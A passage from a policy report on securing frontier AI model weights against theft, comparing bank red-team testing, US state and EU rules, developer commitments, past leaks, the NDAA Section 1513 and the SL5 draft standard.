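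Like the NRC under its new approach, the bank regulators treat the tests as a way to learn, but they keep much more control over them. An EU authority must approve the targets, the intelligence report and the attack plan, and it can reject testers who do not meet the requirements. A bank may use its own staff as testers, but it must bring in outsiders for at least every third test, and the intelligence firm must always be external. The NRC could have dropped its pass-or-fail labels while keeping independent attackers.

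Published cost figures are scarce. BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, a compliance guide from a company that does not have to undergo the tests, gives a typical budget of €150,000 to €500,000 and a duration of 9 to 14 months. The budget is a weak estimate and may not include the bank's own staff time, but even several times that amount would be small for a frontier AI developer. The duration is more reliable, since the Bank of England reports an average of 9 to 12 months for CBEST.

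### What the bank tests found

In 13 tests in 2025, attackers succeeded with 469 separate tactics, or about 36 per test, according to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*. The total counts individual steps, so it does not show how many attacks reached their final target. The weaknesses behind them were often basic:

- unpatched or badly configured computers
- weak passwords, and passwords stored in spreadsheets or shared folders
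- accounts with more access than their users needed
- too little separation between important systems, including between development systems and live ones
- poorly adjusted alarms that missed the early stages of an attack or the removal of data
- helpdesks that did not check who was calling

American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* points out that banks are among the most closely regulated companies in the world. Most of them probably had written policies against these practices, which a document review would have found. The testers found the spreadsheet of passwords, used one of the passwords, and could see whether anybody noticed. In the same round of tests, the banks rated their own handling of threat intelligence above target in every category.

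The poor separation between development and live systems matters especially for AI developers, because their researchers need to experiment on powerful models. A developer could have strict rules for the servers that hold its weights and still leave attackers a route to them through a research machine.

These tests can also interrupt a service or corrupt data, because they attack live systems, so the control team can suspend a test at any time. The findings would show an attacker how to break into the bank, so UK firms remove system names and other technical details from the reports before sending them to the regulator. An AI regulator would need a similar precaution, because a file of unrepaired weaknesses at every frontier developer would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service.

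### What the bank tests miss

The main limit of these tests is that the simulated attackers are much weaker than a state. CBEST testers often imitate state hackers, but they copy methods that investigators have already seen and lack a state's resources. Under the EU rule, an external team needs at least a manager with five years' experience and two testers with two years each. Three people working for 12 weeks provide 36 person-weeks. RAND's OC4 attacker, the weaker of its two state-level classes, has 100 specialists for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks. Many test teams will be larger than the minimum, but a few extra testers would not close the gap.

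Staged attacks also miss part of the threat from long-term insiders. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* recommends simulating malicious employees, because defences inside a network are often weaker than those at its edge. Testers receive an employee's access and see how far they can get. This tests how much damage an insider could do, but not whether the bank would have spotted the insider when hiring, or noticed that a foreign intelligence service was blackmailing a trusted administrator. Testers cannot threaten employees' families, and a test lasting a few months cannot reproduce an agent who behaves perfectly for five years.

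Testing attacks through suppliers presents a similar problem. These attacks were among the most common scenarios in 2025, but testers need permission to attack a supplier, and the EU rule forbids them from touching systems outside the agreed scope. Testers can pretend that a software update contains malicious code and see how the bank responds, but they are unlikely to discover that a real supplier has already shipped such an update.

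Test results also go out of date quickly. A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and recommended combining them with automated checks of a firm's controls. This combination would suit AI developers, whose systems change much more in three years than a nuclear plant does.

Giving testers a head start, or "leg-up", makes up for part of the difference in strength between them and state attackers. Testers who lack a state's stock of undisclosed software flaws can start with the access such a flaw would have given them. At an AI developer, a regulator could give testers an engineer's login and a machine inside the network, then see whether they could copy out a decoy file the size of the real weights before anyone stopped them.

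## What AI developers must do about weight security today, and who checks

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a description of how they secure model weights, and to do what they have described. No US state law requires developers to undergo staged attacks, as nuclear plants and banks do. The European Union's code of practice names the attackers a developer must plan for, but its explicit minimum does not include states.

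### Three state laws with nearly the same words

The California Legislature acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. New York and Illinois put almost identical wording into their own laws.

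The duty applies to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company with billions in investment but little revenue does not have to publish a framework, although its weights may be just as attractive to a thief.

SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. A company whose defences would stop only amateur attackers could comply by describing them accurately.

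The law also gives developers a reason to promise little, because the state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks. A promise of "appropriate access controls" is hard to break, but a developer that promises that two people will approve every copy of the weights risks a fine the first time someone skips the step. A developer can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Utilities had similar freedom to decide which of their assets were critical, and most listed none.

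California considered stronger rules. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt reasonable protections that took account of advanced persistent threats, such as state hackers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, earlier versions of SB 53 included independent audits from 2030 and a maximum penalty of $10 million. Legislators removed the audits and cut the penalty to $1 million to address opponents' objections.

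None of the three laws defines "unreleased". Developers sell access to most frontier models over the internet but keep the weights on their own servers. The duty covers these models if "unreleased" refers to the weights, but if it refers to the model, the duty ends when the model goes on sale, even though the weights are still as worth stealing as before. The first reading makes more sense, but the wording leaves room to argue for the second.

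Developers may also redact their published frameworks to protect their cybersecurity, since a detailed description of their defences would help an attacker. SB 53 requires them to explain in general terms what they removed and to keep an unredacted copy for five years, but not to send that copy to the state. The public therefore cannot compare the full framework with what the developer does, and officials cannot routinely do so either.

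### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires only a description of its approach.

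The bigger difference is that New York will have a dedicated regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and charge developers for its costs. It can make rules to implement the Act and may require developers to send it their frameworks. The office probably cannot impose a security level, because the Act requires developers to describe their practices and follow them, not to reach a standard. It could still learn much more than California's officials do, and the department already has some of the necessary expertise from examining banks' cybersecurity.

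Illinois is the only state to require an outside check. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The signed law kept the duty to cover unreleased weights (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed text that predates the signed law, sets out how the audit would work. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted framework and anything else it reasonably needs, though the developer can require the auditor to work on site and forbid note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer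 has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

These terms are stricter than those for the assessors of government cloud services, but they have three weaknesses for protecting weights. The first is that the audit tests whether a developer complies with its own framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate, so a developer with weak defences would pass if it described them accurately. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work*, which supports the law, calls the audit "relatively modest" for this reason and adds that it will achieve its purpose only if developers publish concrete frameworks.

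The auditor may also lack the right skills. The engrossed text requires it to have access to people with technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models", but an expert on whether a model gives dangerous answers may know little about how an intelligence service breaks into a data centre.

Finally, the developer would send the state a report with permitted redactions, including any that protect its cybersecurity. Officials could ask for access to the report, but the developer could still redact it. A company would have the best grounds for redacting the findings on weight security. Another clause keeps any unredacted report the state holds out of public records, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one in some cases, but the text gives them no clear right to it.

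### Thefts that developers need not report

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report a "critical safety incident", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovered a foreign government had copied its best model would not have to tell any of the three states under these rules until the theft had contributed to an injury, a death or a catastrophe, by which time the thief might have been using the copy for years.

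This was partly a choice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a change that limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. That limit makes sense for a minor malfunction, but a theft of weights does its damage later and out of sight, so a government needs to know about the theft before anyone is hurt. Other laws may sometimes fill the gap. For example, a company listed on a US stock exchange must tell investors about a cyberattack that is material to its business.

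Employees are another possible source of information. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against certain staff who report violations to the authorities. Because breaking the published framework is itself a violation, the ban could protect a security engineer who reports that the company has ignored its own rules on weights. The California Legislature limited the protection to employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and removed contractors, whom an earlier draft had covered. New York's amended RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protection. None of the three laws offers whistleblowers a share of the penalty, unlike the False Claims Act, which offered one to the head of security at MORSECORP.

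### The attackers named in the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty covers models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains what the EU AI Act requires of developers. They may show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds it.

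The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each developer to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The chapter defines the first group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. This is almost exactly RAND's OC3 attacker, so the EU has in effect set a minimum near SL3.

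Whether the minimum requirement covers state attackers depends on the third group, the other attackers a developer expects. Each developer decides for itself who these are, and it could argue that no company can be expected to stop an intelligence service. The Commission could reply that a state is plainly an expected attacker, since US agencies have repeatedly warned about Chinese interest in American models. The code does not settle this, and it gives no definition of a state attacker that an inspector could use.

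The code's list of safeguards resembles a shorter version of RAND's. For weights that the developer has not published, it includes:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device
- strong encryption in storage and transit, with decryption only into temporary memory
- a review at least every six months of which people and programs have access
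- limits on how fast data can leave through the software that handles the weights
- background checks on staff and contractors who could gain access
- periodic tests of employees' integrity

A developer may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective. Several of the more demanding ones, including staged hacking attacks and hardware that keeps weights encrypted during use, apply only "as appropriate". The code calls for outside security reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and the developer judges whether it is. Companies with large security teams could conclude that they need no outside review, but Microsoft had such a team and still left a signing key in use for seven years.

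The code specifies which weights it covers more clearly than the state laws do. The duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them, so putting a model on sale does not end it. But a model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. Raschka calculated that downloadable models are about three months behind the best commercial ones. If that gap persists, most models will lose their protection within months of release. The exemption is reasonable where a thief would gain little that is not already free, but it means that in practice the code protects only the newest models and those that developers have not released.

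European officials also receive more information than their American counterparts. The developer must give the EU's AI Office a report by the time a model goes on the market, or at most 15 business days later. The report must describe the developer's Security Goal, its safeguards and how they meet the goal, including how far they match guidance such as RAND's. The developer may redact this information only where national security law requires it. It must also report a theft of weights to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, whether or not anyone is hurt.

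The AI Office will still depend mainly on documents. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people and pay far more than usual for technical talent. They had written the rules for five to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. The Commission's powers to demand information, access models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

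### What a violation can cost

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement due August 2026 |
| Security level | Developer's own | Developer's own | Developer's own | At least ten professionals with €1 million, plus insiders, for those who follow the code |
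| Who checks | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | State office; the attorney general can sue | Annual independent auditor; the attorney general can sue | AI Office, from the developer's reports |
| Must the developer report a theft of weights that has hurt nobody? | No | No | No | Yes, within five days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

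Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut New York's penalties to a tenth of their original level, which was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The new penalties are close to California's.

A first fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, or about 17 hours of revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in under half an hour. MORSECORP paid more than four times that amount for reporting a false score to the Pentagon. The maximum fine under the grid rules is also higher in practice, because it applies to each day a violation lasts, while the state laws set a limit per violation without mentioning days.

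The EU's maximum fine for the same $20 billion company would be about $600 million. That is enough to justify a large security programme, if the company believes the Commission would impose it. The American fines are too small to change a decision about security spending, and only the state attorneys general can sue for them. The state laws will therefore have to work mainly through publicity and executives' reluctance to be caught making a false statement.

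### What the developers promise

Most leading developers published commitments on weight security before any law required them to. They revise these commitments often, but the 2025 versions show which attackers each company planned to keep out.

- **Google DeepMind** tied its Frontier Safety Framework to RAND's scale. The September version recommended SL2 for most of the dangerous capabilities it tracks, SL3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate it.
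- **OpenAI**, in its April Preparedness Framework, required a set of security controls for models with "High" capability, such as limits on access and layered defences. It named no class of attacker. For "Critical" capability it had yet to write a standard, and promised to halt development until it had one.
- **Meta**, in its February framework, promised protection against hacking and theft for its most dangerous models as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.
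- **xAI**, in its August framework, aimed to stop a motivated attacker who did not work for a state.

Of these four, only Google planned explicitly for an attack by a state, and only for a capability that its models had not yet reached. Google also recommended its security levels to the whole industry, arguing that one company's security does little good if a similar model is easy to steal from a rival. That argument is correct about the public benefit, and it is also the main argument for a mandate. Meta's qualification is the loosest, since a company can call almost any expensive safeguard commercially impracticable.

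### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic has published the most detail about which attackers it does and does not defend against. Its Responsible Scaling Policy assigns models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs) according to how dangerous they could be. These levels are separate from RAND's security levels. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon.

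The security half of the standard covers criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that attack many targets at once with known methods. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with newly invented attacks or by recruiting an insider. It also excludes about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would add little to what these attackers could already do. This may be true of weapons, but a state might want the weights for other reasons, such as saving the cost of training or finding flaws in the model.

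Anthropic said it had put in place more than 100 security controls, including second-person approval for sensitive access and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. RAND recommends such limits for its higher security levels, and they would slow even the attackers that the standard excludes. Anthropic's defences may therefore be stronger than it has formally promised.

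About a week before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed that promise. Version 2.2 of the policy removed "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard covers, defining them as people who have, or can request, continuing access to systems that process the weights. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised the change soon afterwards, because these are the employees best placed to steal a model. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop an insider. Anthropic later signed the EU's code, which counts a senior researcher with access to sensitive systems as an insider threat, so its Security Goal for European regulators has to include people its own standard left out.

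In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as voluntary. California can enforce the framework, so Anthropic could later change the voluntary policy without necessarily breaking the law.

In version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally hold back a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It also distinguished what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. One of its reasons was RAND's 2024 judgement, since partly revised, that SL5 was not yet achievable. A company is right not to promise what it can't deliver, but the change also shows how little the public can rely on a voluntary commitment once it becomes hard to keep.

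The public record is weakest on outside checks. The ASL-3 standard called for independent testing and audits of a sample of controls, with findings reported to Anthropic's management. When Anthropic announced that it had met the standard, the public had to rely on the company's own judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI also hold the kind of general security certificates that business customers ask for, but these mostly concern how a company manages information and protects customers' data. They do not establish whether a team of ten professionals could copy the weights. The first audits under Illinois law are not due until 2028.

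### Stolen weights and other losses

The best-known security failures at AI developers mostly involved something other than weights.

| When | Developer | What got out | How | Weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google | Confidential files on AI chips and data-centre software | An employee copied them | No |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Staff discussions of how its technology works | A hacker entered an internal forum | No |
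| March 2023 | Meta | The LLaMA language model | Someone posted a copy that Meta had shared with approved researchers | Yes |
| January 2024 | Mistral | A compressed copy of an older model | An employee of an early customer posted it | Yes |
| 2025 | xAI | Trade secrets about its Grok model, according to xAI's lawsuit | A departing engineer allegedly took them | Not known |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Names and email addresses of some business users | Hackers broke into an analytics supplier | No |
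| February 2026 (disclosed) | Anthropic | More than 16 million exchanges with Claude | Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic | No (distillation) |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Source code of its programming tool, Claude Code | Anthropic published it by mistake | No |

In the two cases that did involve weights, the developer had given copies to outsiders, and one of the recipients passed the model on. Neither case involved a break-in at the developer, so a rule that covered only its own servers would not have prevented them. The EU code's register of every copy is more relevant, but it would only help trace a leak, not prevent one, unless the developer also controlled what recipients could do with their copies.

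The Google case is the clearest example of insider theft. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. According to the indictment, he pasted the material into a notes application on his company laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He also had a colleague scan his badge at a Google office while he was in China. Google discovered the earlier uploads only in late December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of an AI start-up. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

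Ding could not have moved a frontier model this way, because terabytes of weights are too large to put into PDF files and a limit on outgoing data would have made the transfer extremely slow. But Google failed for well over a year to notice an employee taking documents about its most valuable technology. Ding wrote software for Google's AI data centres. An engineer in a similar post at Anthropic might well have access to systems that process the weights, and so belong to the group that the ASL-3 standard does not cover.

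A breach at OpenAI shows how incomplete the public record may be. The New York Times revealed it in July 2024, more than a year after it happened. According to the newspaper's sources, the hacker read employees' discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had stolen no customer data. It did not tell the FBI either, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The incident-reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois would allow a developer to make the same decisions today, since the hacker took no weights and injured nobody.

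## Proposed mandates: the military AI framework, the SL5 draft standard and RAND's model regimes

In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI systems it buys, including protections for model weights. The instruction is in Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026, the annual law that sets US defence policy. It is probably the closest the United States has come to a weight-security mandate, but Congress left the requirements themselves to the Pentagon. The most detailed public attempt to write such requirements is a draft standard for SL5, which a nonprofit task force released in March 2026. RAND has separately outlined three regimes that could enforce such a standard.

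### Section 1513 and the Pentagon's AI contractors

Section 1513 applies to any AI system the Pentagon acquires and to everything that goes into it, including the weights, source code, training data, development methods and testing software. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), a copy of the text in a public database of AI laws, shows that the requirements will bind any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under a Pentagon contract. A cloud company that holds a developer's weights would therefore have its own obligations, which the state laws do not impose.

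Unlike California, Congress also specified a level of protection. The Pentagon must prioritize the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". The government uses these systems for intelligence, military operations and classified information. They include some unclassified military networks as well as top-secret ones, so the Pentagon could choose a level well below SL5 and still argue that it had complied.

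The law's biggest gap is that it does not cover a developer's newest model, which only its own researchers use, until the Pentagon buys it, even though a thief may want that model most.

A rule that applies through contracts also doesn't cover developers without one. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, mention the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms in February 2026. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). If the designation keeps Anthropic out of defence work, Section 1513 will not cover one of the leading frontier developers.

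### What the suspension of CMMC changes

Congress requires the new framework, "to the maximum extent feasible", to draw on NIST's existing standards and to be "an extension or augmentation" of the Pentagon's existing security programmes, including CMMC. The Pentagon must then put the requirements into its contract rules or take similar action.

Less than seven months after the act became law, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments. Section 1513 still stands, but the suspension removes the checks that an AI framework would have used. Level 3 would have suited frontier developers best, because it is aimed at state hackers and the Pentagon's own staff would have done the assessments. Only self-assessments remain, so if the Pentagon attached its AI requirements to CMMC now, it would rely mainly on developers' own accounts of their security.

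The Pentagon could avoid this problem in two ways. It can still run some assessments itself, and there are few enough frontier developers for it to assess them all. The law mentions CMMC only as an example of an existing programme, so the Pentagon could instead build on its security rules for classified cloud services.

Section 866 of the same act required the Pentagon to standardise its cybersecurity requirements for contractors by 1 June 2026 and to reduce the number of contract-specific rules, according to Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*. Special requirements for AI contractors are hard to reconcile with this. As a partial compromise, Section 1513 provides that, where feasible, any extra requirements should suit all of the Pentagon's software, with some parts written specifically for highly capable AI.

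### The cost-benefit test and the missing deadline

Before it imposes requirements, the Pentagon must weigh their benefits against their drawbacks, including slower AI development. This test is reasonable in principle, because strict security can seriously disrupt research, but the benefits are harder to estimate than the drawbacks. A developer can calculate how many weeks a new approval step would add to a project, but nobody can reliably estimate the harm avoided by preventing a theft.

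The Pentagon's leaders have also indicated that they favour speed. Basumallik and colleagues cite a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials who apply the test with that priority will probably reject the more expensive controls.

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It told the Pentagon to put timelines and milestones in the framework itself, so no schedule is required until the framework exists. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares this with CMMC, which began with a provision in the 2020 NDAA and did not reach contracts until late 2025. At that pace, the AI requirements would take effect around the end of 2031.

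The only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when the Pentagon was due to update the congressional defence committees on its progress. *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, noted soon afterwards that the date had passed. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update or a draft of the framework. The law did not require it to publish either document, so the committees may know more than the public.

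Three neighbouring provisions of the act cover related ground, but none requires a developer to secure its weights:

- Section 1512 required a security policy for AI within the Pentagon by mid-June 2026 and a report on threats and safeguards by 31 August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).
- Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" means at least 500 users a year and excludes systems used only for research, so the assessments could miss a very powerful model with few users.
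- Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). This is the provision closest to the problem of state-level attackers, but it produces only guidance.

### Where existing standards do not fit AI data centres

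Section 1513 rests on the assumption that existing standards are a good starting point for AI. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, examined that assumption in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) for data centres that train frontier models and have a single owner and a single user. It reviewed widely used standards, including NIST SP 800-53 (the basis of FedRAMP) and NIST SP 800-171 (the basis of CMMC), and concluded that they were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls still apply.

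FAI found, for example, that existing standards do not adequately cover access to the systems that store checkpoints. These are copies of a partly trained model, which developers save regularly because a training run can last for months and a machine may fail. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the weights. A company could guard its finished model closely and still leave a copy from the final week of training on a less protected server.

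Network monitoring is another poor fit. Ordinary security tools mainly monitor traffic entering or leaving a data centre. During training, the chips also exchange enormous volumes of data with one another, and FAI warns that inspecting it all may be infeasible. A regulator that copied the power grid's new rule on internal monitoring might therefore require something developers cannot do.

FAI identified further gaps in the small controllers that administrators use to manage servers remotely, in the firmware of specialised chips, and in protection against attackers who pick up signals leaking from equipment. Developers have little power to demand better hardware because only a few companies supply it.

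The analysis compares the standards with the design of AI data centres and does not use evidence from break-ins, so it identifies weak points in the standards but not which ones attackers are most likely to use. It also leaves out shared data centres and those that run finished models for customers, which FAI says raise further problems.

FAI's main recommendation is an overlay, a document that adds to an existing standard or adapts it for a particular use. The overlay would keep the strictest set of controls in NIST SP 800-53 as its base and define weights and checkpoints as critical assets. NIST is developing its own overlays, which it recently renamed Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. An overlay is practical for a mandate because assessors already know the base standard, and it would fit Section 1513's instruction to draw on NIST's work.

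### The SL5 draft standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is also an overlay on NIST SP 800-53. The SL5 Task Force released version 0.1 in March 2026 and updated it in June. The task force, founded in March 2025, brings together about 100 specialists from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. It thanks contributors including security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI, but cautions that they do not necessarily endorse the whole text.

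The SL5 draft standard has 43 controls in 10 families, designed mainly to stop what RAND calls OC5, an attacker with a $1 billion budget. A developer that met all 43 would still not reach SL5. The task force began with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and custom hardware, and plans to add them to the Pentagon's existing requirements for cloud services that hold secret information.

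The task force largely avoids the problem of serving customers from an isolated network by focusing on models that developers use internally, especially those that can automate AI research. These models would run on a network with no outside connections. Their weights would stay in "Weight Enclaves", sealed sections of the network that run only approved software. Researchers would work from the rest of the network and send approved code into the enclaves.

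The enclaves reduce flexibility because each must sit in one building, and any transfer too large for its restricted connection must travel on encrypted disks. The task force acknowledges that these requirements may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

#### What an assessor could check

A regulator could verify some of these controls much more easily than others.

The physical controls leave plenty of evidence. Control PE-2(3) requires a continuous escort for anyone in a secure area who lacks the highest of five internal clearances, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Another control requires every entrance to have a mantrap, which is a small space between two interlocking doors that stops one person from slipping in behind another. An assessor could check every entrance for a mantrap and search the door records for times when someone was inside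 alone. A tester could try to follow an employee in. The records would not show whether an escort understood what a visitor was doing, and a lack of such understanding was the weakness of Microsoft's digital escorts. The assessor could test this by picking a repair from the log and asking the escort to explain it.

Personnel screening is much harder to judge. Control PS-3 requires a developer to screen people before giving them access, using a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. For the two highest clearances, investigators also interview the candidate and their references. The developer must repeat the screening every 13 months at the top level and every 18 months at the lowest. An assessor could check that each person was screened before first getting access, look for overdue repeat screenings, and call a few references to confirm that the interviews took place.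 But a well-prepared foreign agent would also have a complete file, so a complete file is weak evidence that someone is trustworthy.

The network control SC-7(10) is the most promising for a regulator. It requires hardware that caps how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, so the cap holds even if nobody notices the attack. An assessor could inspect the device, confirm that no other cable leaves the enclave, and time how long a dummy file takes to get out. This would directly measure how fast a thief could get data out, without relying on anyone's account of the company's procedures.

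The task force has not yet decided what the cap should be. If a model fills two terabytes and the cap is 100 kilobytes per second, copying the model out would take about 231 days. A thief who first compressed the model to a quarter of its size, losing some quality, would need about 58 days. Until the standard sets a figure, a developer could choose a high cap and still claim to comply. The assessor would also have to account for every disk that leaves the building, because disks bypass the cap.

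#### Who would certify a site

An official must approve the construction of government facilities that hold the most sensitive intelligence. In the draft, the task force gives that role to the AI company's own chief security officer or site security manager. It lists as an open question whether such self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance".

Defence contractors gave themselves inflated scores on a much simpler list of requirements, which suggests that it does not. A chief security officer may be more competent, but would be under pressure to approve a building that had already cost the company a lot of money. A government that adopted the standard as law would need to replace this part first.

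#### What developers cannot do alone

The task force says that government involvement may ultimately be necessary, most clearly in vetting, because private investigators can use only the records that the law lets them see. The government could help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. It also controls access to resources such as encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies for classified data and a programme of trusted chip factories. The task force treats these as preferable or useful, but not essential.

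Privacy law is a further obstacle. California and Illinois restrict how employers collect information about staff, and the task force is unsure whether developers could carry out the monitoring it wants there. It also has not decided how to screen foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices. A federal mandate might have to change some of these rules.

Chip makers would have to act too. The draft calls for AI chips that resist physical tampering and keep data secret even from the computer they are plugged into. According to the task force, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chips are not designed to stop physical attacks. Such features take years to develop. A law that bound only AI developers would leave them dependent on suppliers with no duty to provide these features. RAND believes, however, that builders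 could start now on simpler SL5 sites that only run finished models.

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. That may be too late for the models it most wants to protect. The draft cites Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors. The SL5 team is already building mock data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to the AI safety training programme MATS. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also lists functional prototypes and proposals for joint research with government agencies among the planned outputs.

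The plan does not require developers to activate SL5, and competition gives each of them a reason to wait. Someone with authority over all of them may have to make that decision.

### RAND's three regimes

Mitch and colleagues describe three ways to organise that authority and rate each on the security it would achieve, how likely developers would be to comply, and the burden on industry.

| | Mandatory standards | Authorisation for federal use | Industry certification |
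|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Every developer of high-risk general-purpose models | Developers that want federal business | Developers that volunteer |
| Who runs it | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | An AI extension of FedRAMP | An industry consortium |
| How it checks | Audits, inspections and staged hacking attacks by the government | Vulnerability scans and third-party assessments | Vulnerability scans and third-party assessments |
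| Strongest sanction | Suspension of operations | Loss of authorisation | Loss of certification |
| Security | High | Medium | Medium-low |
| Likelihood of compliance | High | Medium | Medium-low |
| Burden on industry | High | Medium | Low |

A fourth option would leave developers to regulate themselves, with government help on standards, threat intelligence, staff vetting and staged attacks. RAND rates it low for security and compliance, and expects it to impose no burden.

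Only the mandatory regime explicitly aims to stop state-level attackers, and only it includes staged attacks by the government. The other two rely on the methods that missed serious weaknesses at Microsoft.

The ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements. The researchers studied seven US security regimes, interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and reviewed the literature. They then rated each hypothetical regime by reasoning from its design. Mandatory standards score high on compliance, for example, because they would cover every high-risk developer and have strong legal authority. The researchers had no performance data on existing regimes, so they could not check whether regimes with these features work better.

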